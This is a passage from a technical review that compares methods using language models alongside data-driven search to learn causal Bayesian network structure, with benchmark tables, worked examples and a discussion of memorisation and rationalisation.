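ReActBN, from Zhang and colleagues, gives the language model less freedom. It starts from the graph that PromptBN produced in one call. At each step, a program calculates how every possible single-edge change would affect BIC, and the language model picks one of the best changes or stops. A list of graphs already visited keeps the search from returning to them. The table shows distances to the reference graph when using 100 records. These distances compare equivalence classes, so an edge direction that the data cannot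 determine does not count as an error.

| Network | Draft | Plain hill climbing from the draft | ReActBN | Random choice of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Cancer | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Child | 21.6 | 18.2 | 18.0 | 23.4 |
| Insurance | 35.6 | 46.6 | 40.2 | 43.4 |
| Alarm | 41.8 | 43.6 | 35.4 | 43.0 |
| Hailfinder | 76.8 | 63.8 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| Blockchain | 15.2 | 12.2 | 11.0 | not run |
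| Covid | 45.0 | 33.2 | 32.8 | not run |
| Disputed3 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 12.2 | not run |

ReActBN improved the draft on seven of the nine networks. On Asia, the draft was already perfect, and both ReActBN's refinement and plain hill climbing, which always takes the highest-scoring change, made it worse. This is probably because 100 records are too few for weak but true edges to improve the BIC score, so the search deletes edges that would be better labeled undecided.

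The language model's choices helped most when data were scarce. Starting from the same draft with 100 records, ReActBN came closer to the reference than plain hill climbing on seven networks and did worse on one. With 250 records, it did better on four and worse on three.

### Weighing both sources with a formula

LLM-CR, the method of Batool and colleagues, builds one graph with GPT-4o and another with GES, a program that searches for the graph with the best score. It keeps every edge that appears in both and scores each disputed edge:

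score = 0.40 × gain in BIC + 0.25 × drop in leftover dependence + 0.35 × support from the language model

The second term uses a kernel measure to test whether the new parent explains dependence, including nonlinear dependence, that the current parents leave unexplained. The third depends on how many of the model's ten answers supported the edge, and counts for less if their explanations differ in meaning. The method adds any edge with a positive score unless it would create a cycle.

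The towns example shows two weaknesses in this rule. First, the method standardises each term across the disputed edges. If this means subtracting the average, as it usually does, some disputed edges will score above zero even when all of them are false. Suppose GES returned the true towns graph, so that the only disputed edges are A → F and I → F, with BIC changes of −2.6 and −3.0. After standardising, A → F gets a positive score for fit only because its BIC change is less negative than that of I → F.

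Second, the method scores each disputed edge using only the parents that both graphs agree on. GES could equally well have drawn F → M and M → A, which gives a Markov equivalent graph. Temperature would then not be an agreed parent of fuel use, and adding A → F would improve BIC by about 20.

LLM-CR still had the highest F1 on four of five benchmarks, with scores from 0.81 to 0.98. On the fifth, about how people walk, GES alone scored 0.79 and LLM-CR scored 0.68. It isn't always clear that the data helped. On Agro, a six-variable graph about milk filtration, the language model's graph alone scored 0.870. Resolving the disputes lowered this to 0.667. A last step, which reconsiders missing edges that the model strongly supports, brought the score back to 0.871.

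Kitson and Constantinou use a simpler formula. For each pair of variables, they record the probabilities of an edge in each direction, an undirected edge and no edge. They average these over many learned graphs, do the same for the 18 language model responses, and average the two results with equal weight. This keeps doubt about whether an edge exists separate from doubt about its direction, although the two sources have equal weight on both questions.

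The two sources made different mistakes. With 10,000 records, the learning programs found 80 per cent of the true edges and the language models found 60 per cent. The programs gave the right direction for 77 per cent of the edges they found, and the language models for 96 per cent. The programs had a wrong or weak direction for 312 true edges, and fusion corrected 210 of them. Average F1 was 0.76 for the fused graphs, compared with 0.66 for the learned graphs and 0.57 for the language models' graphs. Distance improved less, from 24.7 for the learned graphs to 22.3 for the fused graphs.

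With equal weights, an edge that every learned graph leaves out is dropped only if the language models' average probability for it is below 0.6. If 13 of the 18 responses gave A → F a probability of 0.9, its average would be 0.65. Even if every learned graph left it out, the fused probability would be 0.33, above the threshold of 0.3 for keeping an edge, so the edge would stay even with data from ten million towns. Choosing the best weight for each network would have raised F1 by another 0.027, but Kitson and Constantinou could find that weight only by looking at the true graph. Early attempts to choose it by BIC failed.

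*CauTion* estimates the weights from agreement among algorithms, without the true graph. Three algorithms vote on every pair of variables, and a unanimous vote is final. On Win95pts, a 76-variable network about printer faults, this settled 96.6 per cent of the pairs with 99.6 per cent accuracy. Answering "no edge" for every pair would be right 96 per cent of the time, so the result is less remarkable than it sounds.

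The unanimous pairs then act as an answer key. CauTion asks the language model about 30 of them and measures its accuracy, separately for existence and direction. It measures each algorithm against the majority of the others. The language model's share of the vote on disputed pairs is

α = (a − 0.5)³ / ((a − 0.5)³ + (b − 0.5)³)

where a is the language model's accuracy and b is the algorithms'. If a is 0.80 and b is 0.90, α is 0.30. Suppose two equally reliable algorithms vote against an edge and one votes for it. If the language model also favours the edge, its total is 0.70 × 1/3 + 0.30 = 0.53, and the edge goes in. If the model's accuracy were 0.75, α would be 0.20 and the total 0.46. The model could not change the result, so CauTion would not ask it.

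With 5,000 records and Claude Sonnet 4.6, CauTion had the shortest or joint shortest distance on six benchmarks. On Win95pts, its distance was 28, against 40 for the best algorithm alone. It also performed well with weaker language models, while the distances on Alarm for a rival method that generates the whole graph from one prompt ranged from 13 to 562, depending on the model.

The method assumes that the language model is as accurate on disputed pairs as on unanimous ones. *CauTion*'s own results on Alarm and Win95pts cast doubt on this, because letting the language model settle every disputed pair did worse than a simple majority vote of the algorithms.

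Agreement among algorithms is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all three analyse the same table. If nobody recorded temperature in the towns, all three would probably draw an edge between road ice and fuel use. CauTion would then accept the edge without querying the language model, the only source that might have suggested cold winters as the explanation.

### Using the language model only for direction

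Li and Russo (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, use only the data to determine which pairs of variables may have an edge. Their method treats the results of independence tests as statements that may contradict each other. In their example, tests find that education and race are independent, both unconditionally and given occupation. These results cannot both hold if education and race each influence occupation, because occupation is then a collider. The method ranks the statements by strength of evidence and drops the weakest until the rest fit at least one DAG.

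The language model is given only the variables' names and descriptions, not the data. Li and Russo ask it five times which arrows the graph must or must not contain, and keep only the constraints that appear in all five answers. A required arrow can direct an edge that survived the tests, but it cannot add an edge. In the towns example, the model could not restore A → F once the tests had removed it.

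They tested this on 54 random graphs whose variables come from CauseNet. The table shows average F1. The standard learner is a version of PC that takes the model's arrows as hard constraints.

| Variables | Standard learner | Standard learner with model's arrows | Argumentation | Argumentation with model's arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
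| 15 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The arrows helped both programs, especially on small graphs. With the same arrows, the argumentation program did only a little better than the standard learner, and slightly worse on the largest graphs.

The method is less cautious about an edge's direction than about whether the edge exists. Once an arrow has passed the unanimity rule, the program treats it as a fact and drops independence statements that conflict with it. Where the model's arrows were poor and the test results were good, adding the arrows lowered F1 by an average of 0.12. Asking the model five times does not prevent this, since it can repeat the same mistake each time. The variable descriptions may have added to the loss, which nearly disappeared when the model saw only the variables' names.

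### Gains that may come from memory

A language model that remembers a benchmark graph will seem to correct the data. The table separates results on well-known graphs from results on graphs that a model is less likely to have seen:

| Method | Well-known graphs | Less familiar graphs |
|---|---|---|
| CauTion | Shortest distance on five of six, tied on the other | Best or tied on one newly built network |
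| Fusion (Kitson and Constantinou) | F1 above both sources on 22 of 26 published networks, old and recent | Not reported separately |
| Argumentation (Li and Russo) | F1 up by 0.29 where both arrows and tests were good | F1 up by 0.14, 0.04 and 0.02 with 5, 10 and 15 variables |
| ReActBN, against its own draft | Closer on four of six | Closer on three of three |
| LLM-CR | F1 of 0.71 on Sachs, against 0.50 for the next best | Highest F1 on four of five |
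| DMCD | None | Highest F1 in all three groups |

The results in the right-hand column could still reflect memorisation. In the memorisation test by Batool and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4o named all 11 variables for Sachs but none of the five for Coma, which comes from a 1984 thesis. The test counted only exact matches, so it would have missed a model that had memorised the graph under other names. However, Kitson and Constantinou found that fusion did not help more on networks that a model could still recognise after their variables were renamed.

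*DMCD* offers stronger evidence that memorization doesn't explain the results. Replacing the Tennessee Eastman descriptions with neutral labels cut F1 from 0.21 to 0.07. Renaming the Fluxnet variables and rewording their descriptions raised F1 slightly, to 0.79. So the meaning of the variables matters more than the original wording.

Descriptions can also leak information about the true graph. Li and Russo showed a language model the true graph and had it write the descriptions, with instructions not to state any link. They describe this as a best case rather than realistic documentation.

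### Whether the language model should have a say

Wu and colleagues hold that a language model should not be used to decide whether a causal edge exists or which way it points, and that its answers should not be used as priors. They would use it to suggest where a search begins, which changes to try and how to break cycles, but base every decision on a score or test computed from the data.

Their theoretical argument is that a language model predicts each word from all the words before it, while a causal model predicts each variable from its parents alone. This is true but proves little, because a program that predicts words one at a time can still produce the correct sentence "altitude lowers temperature". Their experiments are more persuasive. The models' causal judgements varied with word order, irrelevant detail and the distance between two variables in a text. Putting true causal facts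 into the prompt made methods based on language models look better than they were. A search guided by a language model but scored only on data did better than both traditional methods and existing methods based on language models.

The best evidence that language models help concerns the direction of edges. In Kitson and Constantinou's study, networks where fusion corrected more directions gained more in F1 (a rank correlation of 0.51), while none of their measures of edge existence predicted the gain. Li and Russo found improvements even though their language model could not add any edges. The evidence is weaker for deciding whether an edge exists, as CauTion's trouble with disputed pairs shows. It therefore seems reasonable to let a language model propose directions that the data don't determine, but to require support from the data for every edge.

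Wu and colleagues' rule is also hard to follow strictly. When two directions score the same, the search's starting point determines which one is kept, so a language model that only suggests where to begin still determines the direction. Breaking a cycle means removing or reversing an edge, which is also a causal decision unless it is based on the score.

### Checking or rationalising

A language model that sees test results can nearly always produce a reason to keep an edge. Given a p-value of 0.39 for A → F, it could correctly respond that 400 towns are too few. For I → F, it could respond that ice matters only in the coldest winters, which might also be true. But if no result would make the model remove the edge, the revision doesn't check the draft against the data.

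Requiring a reason for every edge does not solve this. *GENESIS* (Thorat, Kolla and colleagues, 2026) requires a recorded justification for each edge in the final graph. GPT-5 proposes groups of three variables, and statistical tests score them. If an edge is still uncertain, the method checks whether each variable is in the other's Markov blanket, meaning its parents, its children and the other parents of its children. The data and a second language model must give the same answer. If they don't, a third model, Gemini 3 Pro, compares a direct influence with four alternatives, including an indirect path and a common cause, and decides whether to keep the edge.

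Those alternatives are well chosen, since language models often mistake indirect and common-cause relationships for direct edges. Using models from different companies should also reduce shared errors somewhat. The Markov blanket step is less sound. House size and winter temperature both influence fuel use, so each is in the other's blanket although neither affects the other. An uncertain M → H edge would pass this step with a recorded justification.

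By design, GENESIS reports a justification for every edge. On Asia, the blanket check settled 78 per cent of the edges and the third model settled 22 per cent. These shares fit a graph with nine edges, and the reference graph has eight, so at least one false edge also had a justification. With 1,000 records, the average distance was 0.3 on Asia and 6.8 on Child, where an earlier hybrid method reached 2.8. All five test networks are well-known benchmarks, and the prompt for Asia names the network and describes parts of its structure.

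One could test directly whether a model is rationalising its draft graph by giving it false test results. If it relies on the tests, it would start deleting true edges. If it is rationalising, it would return much the same graph. The closest comparison in these studies is in ReActBN, where the language model's choices led to a better graph than random choices on five of six networks. But all six are well-known benchmarks, so the model's choices may have been based on a memorised graph.

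An analyst can make it harder to excuse edges that fail a test by fixing the rule for removing edges before showing the model any results. The analyst can also ask the model in advance what else could explain an association between the two variables in each edge it proposes. For I → F, a good answer would be cold winters. The analyst could then hold winter temperature fixed in the test, or start recording it if the data don't include it.
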